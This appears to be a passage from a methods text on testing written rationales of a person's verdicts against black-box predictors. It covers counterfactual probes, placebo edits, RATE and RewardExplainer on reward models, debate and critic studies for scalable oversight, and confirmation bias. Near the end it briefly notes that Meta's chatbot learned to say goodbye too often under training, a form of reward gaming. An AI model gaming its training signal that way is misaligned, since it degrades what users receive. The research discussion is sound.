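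The second set concerned children who cross illegally. People seemed to excuse a group of children but not a group that included an adult. The researchers predicted four differences and eight cases of no difference, and were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. The last set concerned pedestrians whom people value less, such as a man compared with a woman. When there was no crossing signal, people seemed to treat these pedestrians almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers were right about all four differences they predicted and all four cases of no difference, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

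The invented developer could use the method the same way. He wouldn't need the manager's verdicts to compare A with the black box, so he could run both on thousands of drafts she has never seen and read the ones where the black box confidently disagrees with A. If many of these were replies to customers who had written before, he could try adding a clause about them to A. He wouldn't use the held-out drafts until he had settled the wording.

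### Automating the search

Reading through disagreements is slow, and few researchers have 15 million decisions to train a network on. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Their black box was Centaur, a model trained on people's behaviour in a large collection of psychology experiments, which they could apply without further training. They used Qwen3-32B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to revise the theory.

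The system was tested on one task, in which people saw two fictitious products, each approved or disapproved by four experts, and chose which one seemed better. They did this 96 times and knew how reliable each expert was, from 90% down to 60%. The theories were short computer programs that predicted these choices. The system found the choices that Centaur had predicted noticeably better than the current program, gave them to Qwen3-32B with the program's code, and prompted it for an improved version. It did this five times in each run, with ten runs from each of three starting programs.

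The researchers scored the programs with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. The final programs averaged 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, and the best reached 71.7. One of the best gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which put it between two familiar theories: that people follow the best expert, and that they weigh up all four.

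This demonstration is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Binz and colleagues fitted each program to every participant's choices and don't report testing the programs on held-out choices. The best program was the best of 30 runs and leads Centaur by less than one point, so luck could explain its lead. The paper claims that the programs predict people at the noise ceiling, but it compares them with Centaur, not with participants' repeated answers.

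The researchers chose participants who were not in Centaur's training data, which suggests that it was trained on other people doing the same task. Centaur might predict less accurately on an unfamiliar task, and the system could not detect this because it only looks for choices that Centaur predicts well. A model trained on thousands of people may also predict what most managers would approve but not what this support manager would, so the system could revise A until it described the average manager.

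### Scarce verdicts and new kinds of case

In the Moral Machine study, the readable theories did well even with few decisions to learn from, and more data hardly improved them. The neural network did badly on small datasets and overtook the theories only as the data grew. This fits the expectation that written principles help most when verdicts are scarce.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a version of the nested comparison. They gave the network the written principles from their first round, six contrasts such as old against young, as extra inputs. These inputs improved predictions with smaller datasets but made no visible difference with larger ones, presumably because the network could then learn the contrasts from the data alone.

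However, the researchers had found those contrasts with the help of a network trained on far more decisions, and the site's designers had built them into the dilemmas. Someone with only the small dataset might never have thought of them. For a developer with 100 verdicts, the fair test is to write the rationale from the same 10, 25, 50 or 100 verdicts that the black box gets, and to score both on the same held-out set at each size.

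Movva and colleagues have some evidence from individual annotators in Community Alignment, which records who made each choice. Annotators differed most over whether they liked paragraphs or bulleted lists. The researchers estimated each annotator's preference on this one feature from at most 16 of their conversations and used the average person's preferences for everything else. The AUC on the annotator's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%, and it rose faster when the estimate used conversations whose two responses differed most in layout. The gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that black-box personalisation methods might achieve more.

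Evidence on new kinds of case is harder to find. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that economic theories may transfer to new settings better than machine-learning models that predict better in familiar ones, but they leave this for future work. It is reasonable to guess the same about rationales, since an apology means much the same in a reply about a lost parcel as in one about a wrong bill, while a black box trained on billing complaints may have relied on words like "invoice". But the manager may care about apologies only when the company is at fault, in which case A could fail as badly as the black box.

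The developer can test this by fitting both A and the black box to billing complaints and scoring them on late deliveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's score falls from 78% on billing complaints to 75% on late deliveries, while the black box's falls from 84% to 70%. He would then have reason to use the black box for familiar kinds of complaint and A for new ones, at least until the manager had judged enough of the new ones to retrain the black box.

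### Keeping a rationale that predicts less well

Even if A predicts less well than the black box, doesn't improve it, and transfers no better, one might still keep it because a person can inspect and edit it. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly say that they may give up some predictive power for a theory that is easier to explain.

The strength of this argument depends on which predictor makes the decisions. If the system follows A, anyone who reads A knows the rule it is applying, apart from questions of interpretation, but the system gives six more wrong verdicts per 100 drafts than it would with the black box. If the system follows the black box and A is only its published explanation, then A is wrong about the system's behaviour on 14 drafts in 100. A manager who read A and concluded that no draft without an apology would go out could be wrong.

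A description can also help repair the black box, as when Movva and colleagues reversed the labels that rewarded unsafe answers on LMArena. When they applied the same correction to the site's chatbot rankings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. These changes did not make the predictions of LMArena users' choices more accurate. Those users had preferred the unsafe answers, so a model that marks such answers down should predict their choices slightly worse. The benefit appears only when we judge the model by a different standard, such as safety.

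Inspection can also catch features that predict well for bad reasons. Agrawal and colleagues mention medical image models that had learned to recognise details specific to a hospital, which helped on the training images but had nothing to do with patients' health. They argue that having a person choose which features to add to a theory helps keep out irrelevant ones like these. But a person may accept a feature only because it sounds sensible.

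The argument from editing can therefore hold even if the rationale is no more accurate than the black box, as long as the edited clause affects the predictions. If the developer removes a clause that never affected them, he will wrongly believe he has fixed the problem. He can check by making the edit and seeing which verdicts change.

Suppose the invented manager now wants to see every refund above £200 before it goes out. If the system follows A, the developer can add that clause in a minute, run the new version on old drafts, and confirm that only the decisions on those refunds have changed. If it follows the black box, he has to relabel examples, retrain it, and check that it holds back the large refunds and treats other drafts as before. He could also put the £200 rule in front of the black box as a separate filter, which would make the change and keep the extra six points.

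## Asking the person about deliberately altered cases

The developer in the invented example still can't tell whether the manager approves drafts because they apologise or because they are short. The held-out drafts and the black-box predictor can't show him which, because apologies and brevity usually occur together in her data. But he can separate the two by taking a short draft that apologises, replacing the apology with a neutral sentence of the same length and asking the manager for a verdict. A implies that she will reject the altered draft, and B that she will approve it.

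Records seldom contain two cases that differ in only one respect, so the developer can create the missing case by changing one feature of an old one and then ask the person for a verdict on it. The new case is called a counterfactual probe.

### How to run a probe

A probe has four steps:

1. Choose a case and change the feature that the rationale names, leaving everything else alone.
2. Give the altered case to the reader and record the verdict that each rationale implies.
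3. Mix the altered case with ordinary ones and ask the person for a verdict, without mentioning any rationale.
4. Compare her verdict with the recorded predictions.

Recording the predictions beforehand stops the developer from reinterpreting a failed rationale to fit the result. Otherwise, if the manager approved the altered draft, the developer might decide that "we know this is frustrating" had counted as an apology.

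He should make edits in both directions. Removing the apology from drafts she would approve tests whether she needs one, and adding an apology to drafts she would reject tests whether it is enough. Rationale A implies that both edits will change her verdict. If only the removals do, a better rationale would be that she rejects drafts without an apology but may have other requirements too. An added apology can also fail to change her verdict because the draft has a separate fault, such as giving the wrong refund.

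Deleting a 15-word apology also shortens the draft, which would make approval more likely if B were true. Replacing the apology with a neutral sentence of the same length avoids this, but the new sentence must not give her another reason to approve or reject the draft.

### Noise, placebo edits and blinding

Some of the manager's verdicts would change even if the developer changed nothing. Assume, as before, that she gives her usual verdict 90% of the time and approves 60% of drafts. On a second look, she would then reject about 15% of the drafts she had approved and approve about 23% of those she had rejected. The second figure is higher because rejections are rarer, so unusual verdicts make up a larger share of them. If the developer removed the apologies from approved drafts and counted every rejection as a success, A would appear to succeed sometimes even if apologies didn't matter.

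For comparison, he uses placebo edits, which are changes of similar size to a feature that no rationale mentions, such as whether the date or the order number comes first in the draft. The rejection rate after placebo edits reflects her ordinary inconsistency and any harm done by the editing itself, such as an awkward join between sentences. The effect of the apology is the rejection rate after removing it minus the rejection rate after placebo edits.

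The manager should not know which drafts have been altered or what the tester is testing. If she knows the test is about apologies, she may answer based on her opinion of apologies. The tester also should not remind her that she approved the original, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often defended choices they had never made. It also helps if whoever writes the edits doesn't know which verdict the tester hopes for.

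Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, use similar blinding with language models as judges. One judge scores answers against a criterion, such as citing primary sources, while another scores their overall quality without seeing the criterion. The researchers keep a question only if the answers that meet the criterion also get clearly better scores from the blind judge. A high score from the informed judge alone might only confirm that the model could read the criterion. But both judges are the same model with different instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the judges' biases are not independent.

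A plain draft may seem friendlier to the person just after a curt one, so the developer should shuffle the drafts. If she sees two versions of one draft close together, she will probably spot the difference and guess what he is testing. He can leave several weeks between them, or show her only one version of each draft, chosen at random.

### When an edit changes more than intended

Language models often change more of a text than they were asked to, which can make an irrelevant feature look important. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem in tests of what reward models respond to and proposed a correction. The same unrequested changes can mislead when a person is judging.

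In one test, researchers added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. But one review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of" scored −7.6, and the rewritten version, which began "Great to see some of", scored −5.6. Someone comparing only these two versions would conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points.

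The correction is to rewrite the review a second time, restoring the feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions. The restored review began "It was great to see some of" and again scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. For a response y that has the feature, the estimate is:

effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Here R is the reward model's score, Re(y, 0) is y rewritten without the feature, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is that version rewritten to restore it. For a response that lacks the feature, the researchers add it and then remove it. They average the estimates over many responses, and can average separately over those that had the feature and those that lacked it, because gaining a feature may not have the same effect as losing it. As they added more spelling mistakes, the single-rewrite estimates became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimates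 stayed near zero.

To use this with the invented manager, the developer would replace R with her verdict, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. He would have the model remove the apology from a draft and then put one back, and he would compare her verdicts on those two versions, leaving out the original. If the model tidies both versions equally, the tidying can't explain a difference between her verdicts.

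The proof that this works makes two assumptions, and either could be false. The first is that the unintended changes are the same whether the edit adds or removes the feature. A model might make the whole draft warmer when it adds an apology and colder when it removes one. The estimate would then include the effect of the warmth in the effect of the apology. The second assumption is that unintended changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If the model dropped the refund from both versions, the manager might reject both, and the apology would seem not to matter. Reber and colleagues say that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective, so the developer has to read them. For a few dozen drafts, he could write the edits himself.

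Simple comparisons of long and short responses suggested that several real reward models strongly favoured length, but the double-rewrite correction made the estimated effects much smaller. The researchers suggest that much of what people call length bias may come from other features of longer responses.

### Choosing cases on which the rationales disagree

Most randomly chosen drafts can't separate A from B. Vision scientists have the same problem when they compare computer models of how people recognise objects. Many different models read ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which model is most like a person.

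Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which the models disagreed. To find an image that model M would read as a 7 and model N as a 3, they used this score:

c(x) = min{p_M(7 | x), 1 − p_M(3 | x), p_N(3 | x), 1 − p_N(7 | x)}

Here p_M(7 | x) is the probability M assigns to image x containing a 7. The score is the smallest of the four values, so values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.85 would give a score of 0.8. The score is high only if M assigns a high probability to a 7 and a low probability to a 3, while N does the reverse. If both models assigned a high probability to a 7, the values for N would be close to zero, and so would the score. The researchers started with random noise and had a program adjust the pixels to raise the score. They accepted an image if it scored at least 0.75.

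The researchers compared nine models, which makes 36 pairs, and chose 20 images for each pair. Thirty people then looked at these 720 images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. The model that best matched their ratings had learned what each digit looks like, while most of the other models had learned only how to tell digits apart. But it still fell short of the noise ceiling, and it did worse than those other models on the ordinary digits. The developer therefore needs a score on ordinary cases as well as the result on chosen ones.

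When the researchers set two of the weaker models against each other, people saw nothing recognisable in many of the images, which was evidence against both models. The developer won't get such a clear warning that both explanations are wrong. If A and B imply opposite verdicts and the manager can only approve or reject, each verdict will match one of them, even if neither describes her reasons. He should therefore check how often the better explanation matches her verdicts, as well as which one does better. If A fully described her reasons, it would match about 90% of her verdicts, because that is how often she gives her usual one.

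The method also works with text. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, nine language models predicted the answers about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. The researchers then searched for pairs of real sentences on which two models strongly disagreed, and found many significant differences. In one pair, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to a sentence about the causes of rust, but all ten people who saw the pair chose the one about rust. The models are now very old, but the advantage of choosing the pairs doesn't depend on their age.

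These researchers had people choose between two sentences because ratings of single sentences shift with what people have just read. Choosing between two also gives more statistical power. If annotators normally compare two responses, a developer should have them compare pairs here too, and show each pair in both orders. Pairs suit the invented manager less well, because she judges one draft at a time and two drafts that differ only in an apology would show her what he was testing.

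### The manager judges the chosen drafts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer finds 30 new drafts the manager hasn't seen. All are short and open with an apology, so A and B both imply approval. He divides them at random into three groups of ten and gives each group a different edit:

| Edit | A implies | B implies | Manager approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence in place of the apology | Reject | Approve | 3 of 10 |
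| Relevant detail added, up to 200 words | Approve | Reject | 9 of 10 |
| Placebo: date and order number change places | Approve | Approve | 9 of 10 |

A and B predict different decisions on 20 of the drafts, and the manager's decisions match A's predictions on 16 of them: seven drafts without an apology that she rejected, and nine long ones that she approved. If her decisions were equally likely to match either rationale, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time (two-sided test). These 20 chosen drafts therefore give evidence for A over B that the 100 random drafts could not.

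The even split between the two kinds of disagreement keeps a manager's generosity from favouring A or B. If all 20 had been long drafts with apologies, a generous manager could have approved every one, giving A 20 points and B none. With ten of each kind, approving everything gives A and B ten points each.

The placebo group provides evidence about the effect of the apology itself, as well as about which rationale is better. The person approved nine of the ten drafts with the placebo edit, but only three of the ten with the apology removed. A difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time if the two edits had the same effect. Making the drafts longer had no visible effect, although ten drafts are too few to rule out a modest one.

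The developer was also somewhat lucky, because a test with 20 drafts would reach the usual 5% significance level only about 30% of the time if the manager's true rate of siding with A were two thirds. The 95% confidence interval for her rate runs from 58% to 92%, but it applies only to drafts on which A and B disagree. The developer's best estimate of how often A will be right about next week's mail is still the 78% from the random held-out drafts.

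Another rationale could still be correct even though A did better than B. The manager may want some recognition of the customer's trouble, and an apology may be only the most common way to give it. When the developer took out the apology, he also removed that recognition. He can test this possibility by replacing the apology with "that must have been frustrating" in another set of drafts. If she approves them, he should widen the rationale.

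### Explanations that fail when the text changes

A reward model can score thousands of altered cases, and its scores aren't affected by fatigue or memory of earlier cases. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test explanations of reward models' preferences. A language model receives two responses, labelled to show which one the reward model scored higher, and writes short explanations of the difference. Another model then adds the feature named in an explanation to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

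The researchers tested three explanations for each of 300 pairs. In an easier check, a judge model saw an explanation and both responses, and had to pick the response that the reward model preferred. The table gives the results for one reward model, FsfairX:

| Writer of the explanations | Picks the preferred response | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
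| Qwen3-4B, before training on edits | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on edits | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

GPT-4o's explanations identified the preferred response about 75% of the time, but both edits moved the score as claimed only about 36% of the time. The 75% is closer to a check that the known label can be recovered from the explanation than to a held-out score, because GPT-4o wrote each explanation for the same pair used to test it and already knew which response had won.

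To improve the explanations, He and colleagues trained smaller models to favour explanations that had passed both edits over ones that had not. With Qwen3-4B, the share that passed both rose from 32% to 48%, and the share that identified the preferred response rose from 74% to 92%. The model also improved on pairs it had not seen in training. But across three reward models and three trained explainers, only 38% to 48% of explanations passed both edits, so more than half still failed at least one.

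These pass rates are hard to judge without a placebo, and the researchers don't report how often unrelated edits moved the score in the claimed direction. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, an explanation would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The researchers also made each edit only once, so a poor edit could make a good explanation fail.

An altered case can also appear to confirm an explanation when the score changed for another reason. One explanation was that the reward model favours a direct answer before any context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response contradicted itself about whether they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But the added sentence also made the answer clear and correct, so the increase may have had little to do with the answer's position.

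RATE, RewardExplainer and *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* all use models as judges, so their figures don't estimate how often explanations of a person's verdicts would pass. Training on edits would also be impractical with one manager, since He and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of responses and tested several explanations for each. The developer could instead try many edits on his black-box predictor and show the manager only the most informative ones. But the predictor may have learned the same accidental link between brevity and apology.

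Another way to save effort is to alter cases and assume the person's verdict. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask someone to choose between two examples, such as two mushrooms, and to say which features mattered. If she mentions only colour, the program swaps the mushrooms' other features and records the same choice for the new pair. This gives the learning system more examples from each answer, and in the researchers' experiments it learned people's preferences from fewer comparisons. But the method assumes that she mentioned everything that influenced her, and the shoppers who chose between identical stockings never mentioned position, which had influenced them. If the manager said that only the apology mattered when length mattered too, some of the assumed verdicts would be wrong. The developer could ask her to judge a sample of the swapped cases before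 trusting the rest.

### Changing several features at once

Social scientists have long studied judgement by altering cases, usually varying several features at once. In a factorial vignette survey, people judge short fictional scenarios whose details researchers vary systematically. In a conjoint survey, people judge or choose between profiles, such as descriptions of job applicants, that differ in several randomly chosen ways.

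The invented developer could vary whether a draft apologises, whether it is short, whether it offers a refund and whether the company was at fault. Two options for each feature make 16 kinds of case, so with five of each kind the manager would judge 80 cases. Half of them would contain an apology, so he could estimate the effect of apologising by comparing her approval rates for the two halves. He could reuse the 80 verdicts for each of the other features. Testing the four features separately with the same precision would take about 320 verdicts.

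This design can also show whether one feature changes the effect of another. A manager might want apologies only when the company is at fault, and a series of probes on billing errors would never reveal that. The developer could check by comparing the effect of an apology in the 40 cases where the company was at fault with its effect in the other 40. The standard error of that comparison is about twice that of the average effect of apologies, so he might need more cases.

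People don't always act as they say they would in a survey. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested how closely the two match in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. As MIT News explains, many Swiss municipalities held referendums between 1970 and 2003 in which voters decided which immigrants could become citizens. The researchers compared the effects of immigrants' characteristics in those votes with their effects in surveys about hypothetical immigrants. The surveys matched the votes well. Estimates from the best design, in which people evaluated two immigrants side by side, were on average within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

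This is good evidence that altered cases can reveal what influences a group of people. The evidence is weaker for predicting one person, which is what the developer wants to do. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared people's hypothetical answers with their later behaviour. They described 12 versions of a research project to each of 1,000 Hungarians and asked how willing they would be to donate their social media data. The answers showed no sign of fatigue between the first six versions and the last six. Nine months later, the researchers ran a real project and invited the 769 people who were still eligible. Of these, 62% consented and 21% donated their data.

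People's stated willingness was moderately correlated with how far they went. The correlation measure, eta, was 0.28, which means the stage they reached accounts for only about 8% of the variation in their stated willingness. Attitudes were more closely related to what people said, while demographic characteristics were more closely related to what they did. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe the wider evidence on such surveys as mixed.

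Donating data took far more effort than saying one would, since people had to download files from Facebook and Google and upload them again. Approving a draft takes the manager the same effort in a test as in her normal work, so her answers should be a better guide to her behaviour. Still, she may be more lenient if she knows no customer will read the draft. The developer could ask her permission to slip altered drafts into her ordinary queue over the next month without saying which they are. He would need to hold back every altered draft she approved, so that no customer received a reply he had made worse on purpose.

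## Searching for counterexamples with an adversary

The manager's verdicts on the edited drafts favoured rationale A, the apology rule, over rationale B, the length rule. But the developer chose every edit himself, so he could only find faults in A that he had already thought of. He could look for others by reading the 22 held-out drafts on which A was wrong. However, if the manager gives her usual verdict 90% of the time, about nine of those would be her slips. Once he had read the drafts, he also couldn't use them to test a revised rationale. He could also reward someone else for finding drafts on which A fails.

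### The game

The critic, either a colleague or a language model, sees the rationale R and proposes a case x. The reader records R(x), the verdict that the rationale implies, and the person judges x without knowing what anyone expects. The critic wins if the person's verdict y(x) differs from R(x) and differs again when she judges x a second time.

Without the second judgement, a critic could succeed just by submitting many drafts. If it submitted 100 apologetic drafts that the invented manager would normally approve, she would reject about ten by accident on the first judgement, but only about one on both. The developer should also reward each kind of failure only once. Otherwise the critic would do best by submitting one successful draft repeatedly with the names changed.

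A critic could instead argue against the rationale. It might write that managers in customer service care about accuracy, and that accurate drafts just tend to include apologies. This could be true, but the developer would have to decide how good the argument is, and a language model can argue plausibly against a true rationale as well as a false one. A draft is easier to check because the reader and the manager can each judge it without hearing from the critic. Judging drafts is also the manager's job, whereas people are often wrong about what influenced them. However, a draft shows only that A fails somewhere, while a good argument might explain why.

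### What critics who argue have achieved

Most research on AI critics concerns arguments, because developers hope arguments will help people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks an answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

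Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so debate took people from below chance to a little above it. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. On questions about a related point rather than the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this was not statistically significant.

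*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Human accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a session with a single adviser. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who received help from a model had no overall advantage. However, the researchers compared them with a model that was already very accurate, or with people who had simply consulted one.

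Models have been less consistent judges than people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

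*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. In the study, one model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models tested, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with consultancy. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In a sample of the judge's correct verdicts from one of the combinations where the critic didn't help, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

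In the successful combinations, the critic gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. A judge can check such a counterexample without trusting the critic. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. These results suggest a promising hypothesis about when critics help, but they don't establish a general rule, because there were only five combinations, all on problems with definite answers.

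None of these studies tried to find out why a person approves things. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, the facts don't depend on the judge's opinion, so it is good if a sound argument changes her mind. The developer, however, wants to predict the support manager's own verdicts, and a persuasive critic might change them. The developer can read the critic's arguments and use them to decide which drafts to test, but the manager should see only the drafts.

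### Testing only the cases that fit

A critic who has to produce drafts may still choose ones that don't reveal the explanation's errors. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would be told that it fitted, as would happen with any other set that matched their guess.

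*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. These six tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that agreed with it. People whose first announcement was wrong tried 0.24 contradicting sets for every one that agreed.

Psychologists called this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of it is better understood as a positive test strategy, which is a tendency to test cases that one expects to have the property in question. This isn't always a mistake. Whether it works depends on how the guess is wrong, as the table shows for rationale A:

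| How A is wrong | A draft that exposes the error | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| She approves only some drafts that apologise | Apologises, but she rejects it | Drafts that apologise |
| She approves all of these and some others | Doesn't apologise, but she approves it | Drafts that don't apologise |
| She approves only some of these and some others | Either of the above | Both |

The second row usually applied to Wason's participants, because their guesses were too narrow. Only a test case that didn't fit their guess could reveal this. The developer doesn't know which row applies to A, so he needs drafts of both kinds.

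Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models tend to make the same mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models number puzzles like Wason's and allowed 45 guesses and tests for each. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more sets contradicting their own guesses generally did better. The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last test and try something with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the instruction to try opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but the instruction to look for two rules lowered it to 13%.

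*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The obvious guess is something narrower, such as "vertebrates", and the model has to try an insect or a worm to discover the mistake. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the puzzles, and only 27% of its tests were examples of its own guess. For models that don't reason before answering, 66% to 82% of tests were examples of their own guess, and none of these models solved more than 41% of the puzzles.

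Both teams mostly used rules that were broader than the obvious guess, so these results don't show that trying to break one's guess is always better. Confirmation bias also doesn't seem to be the only cause of failure. Switching on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, one of Jhaveri and colleagues' models, raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, although it tried far fewer sets that contradicted its guesses. Newer models may also need less prompting. But the developer can, with almost no effort, ask the critic separately for apologetic drafts that the manager would reject and unapologetic ones that she would approve.

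### Running the search

The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Give the critic the rationale and some ordinary cases, and ask for new cases on which the rationale would fail in each direction.
2. Screen the cases before the person sees them. The reader confirms which verdict the rationale implies, and someone familiar with the work removes any case that would never arise.
3. Mix the remaining cases with ordinary ones and ask the person for verdicts, without mentioning the rationale or the critic.
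4. Have her judge the surprising cases again later, along with some unsurprising ones so that she can't tell which verdicts are in doubt.
5. Look for what the confirmed failures have in common and revise the rationale.
6. Test the revised rationale on fresh cases, and let the critic attack it again.

The developer has to screen out unrealistic drafts before he learns the manager's verdicts. Otherwise, he would be tempted to call a draft unrealistic because its rejection counted against A.

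In an invented example, the critic writes 30 realistic drafts that satisfy A by apologising before offering a fix, and the manager rejects nine. If A fully described her reasons and she gave an unusual verdict 10% of the time, she would reject about three. She would reject nine or more in only about one in 500 such tests, so A is almost certainly incomplete.

However, the developer already knew that A was imperfect, because it was wrong on 22 of the 100 ordinary drafts. If A fails equally often on ordinary drafts that apologise, the manager would reject six or seven out of 30 such drafts, so nine rejections don't prove that the critic did better than chance. The content of the rejected drafts is more informative than their number. Eight of the 30 drafts contain apologies that blame the customer, such as "we're sorry you entered the wrong card number", and the manager rejected seven of them.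 The manager rejected only two of the other 22, which is about what noise alone would produce.

The second look helps to separate real failures from slips. Let k be the number of drafts among the 30 that she would usually reject. The expected number of rejections is:

0.9k + 0.1(30 − k) = 9

This gives k = 7.5, or a quarter of the drafts. A draft she has rejected once therefore has a 75% chance of being one she usually rejects, and a draft she has rejected twice has a 96% chance. If she again rejects all seven drafts that blame the customer and now approves the other two, the developer can be fairly confident that the seven are real counterexamples and that the two were slips.

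He revises A to say that she approves drafts that apologise before offering a fix and don't blame the customer. The revised rationale matches 27 of her 30 original verdicts, while A matched 21. But he wrote the new clause to fit those drafts, so he needs to test it on new ones. Suppose he collects 20 more drafts that apologise before offering a fix, about different complaints, and ten of them blame the customer. She rejects eight of those ten and approves nine of the others. The revised rationale predicts 17 of the 20 verdicts correctly, and A predicts 11. Neither he nor the critic had seen these verdicts when he wrote the clause.

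The clause may still make little difference to ordinary mail. If the drafting system blames the customer in only one draft in 50, adding the clause can't raise the rationale's accuracy on ordinary drafts by more than two percentage points. It could still be worth having, because the manager particularly wouldn't want to send those replies.

### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is a case on which the person's considered verdict differs from the one the rationale implies. A single rejection doesn't establish a considered verdict, because it might be noise, or she may have misread the draft or thought it was for another customer. Having her judge the draft again after a few weeks is better than asking her to explain the rejection, which might lead her to invent a reason and stick to it. If she suspects a mistake without being prompted, the developer can correct the record.

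The reader can also misapply the rationale. Suppose it treats "we regret that you feel this way" as an apology and the manager rejects the draft. She may want an apology but not consider this to be one. The developer could then define "apology" more carefully instead of abandoning the rationale, but he would have to test the new wording like any other revision.

Unstated exceptions are harder to deal with. A implies that the manager will approve a draft that apologises and then promises a refund of £10,000 for a late parcel. She would reject it, and the developer might reasonably object that A was only meant for drafts with the right refund. But if he can add such conditions after every failure, nothing will ever count against A, so he should write down A's scope before the search begins. If the scope includes only drafts with correct facts and refunds, the screener can remove the £10,000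 draft before the manager sees it. Any condition the developer adds after seeing a failure is a revision, and it makes the rationale more complicated.

Some cases may be too strange to matter. The manager would presumably reject a draft that apologised 40 times, but this isn't a practical objection to A if the drafting system never writes such a draft. It becomes a practical objection if the developer trains the system to satisfy A, because the training might reward repeated apologies. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often in a similar way. So the screener should know whether the developer will use the rationale only to sort existing drafts or also to train the drafting system.

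Judges and lawyers have long tested rules with imaginary cases. When a lawyer proposes a rule that would decide a case in her client's favour, a judge may describe another situation where the rule would lead to an absurd result. The lawyer can accept the result, narrow the rule or argue that the imaginary case differs in some way that matters. She can also argue that the result isn't absurd and that the judge should change his mind. This last reply doesn't help a developer who only wants to predict the manager's verdicts.

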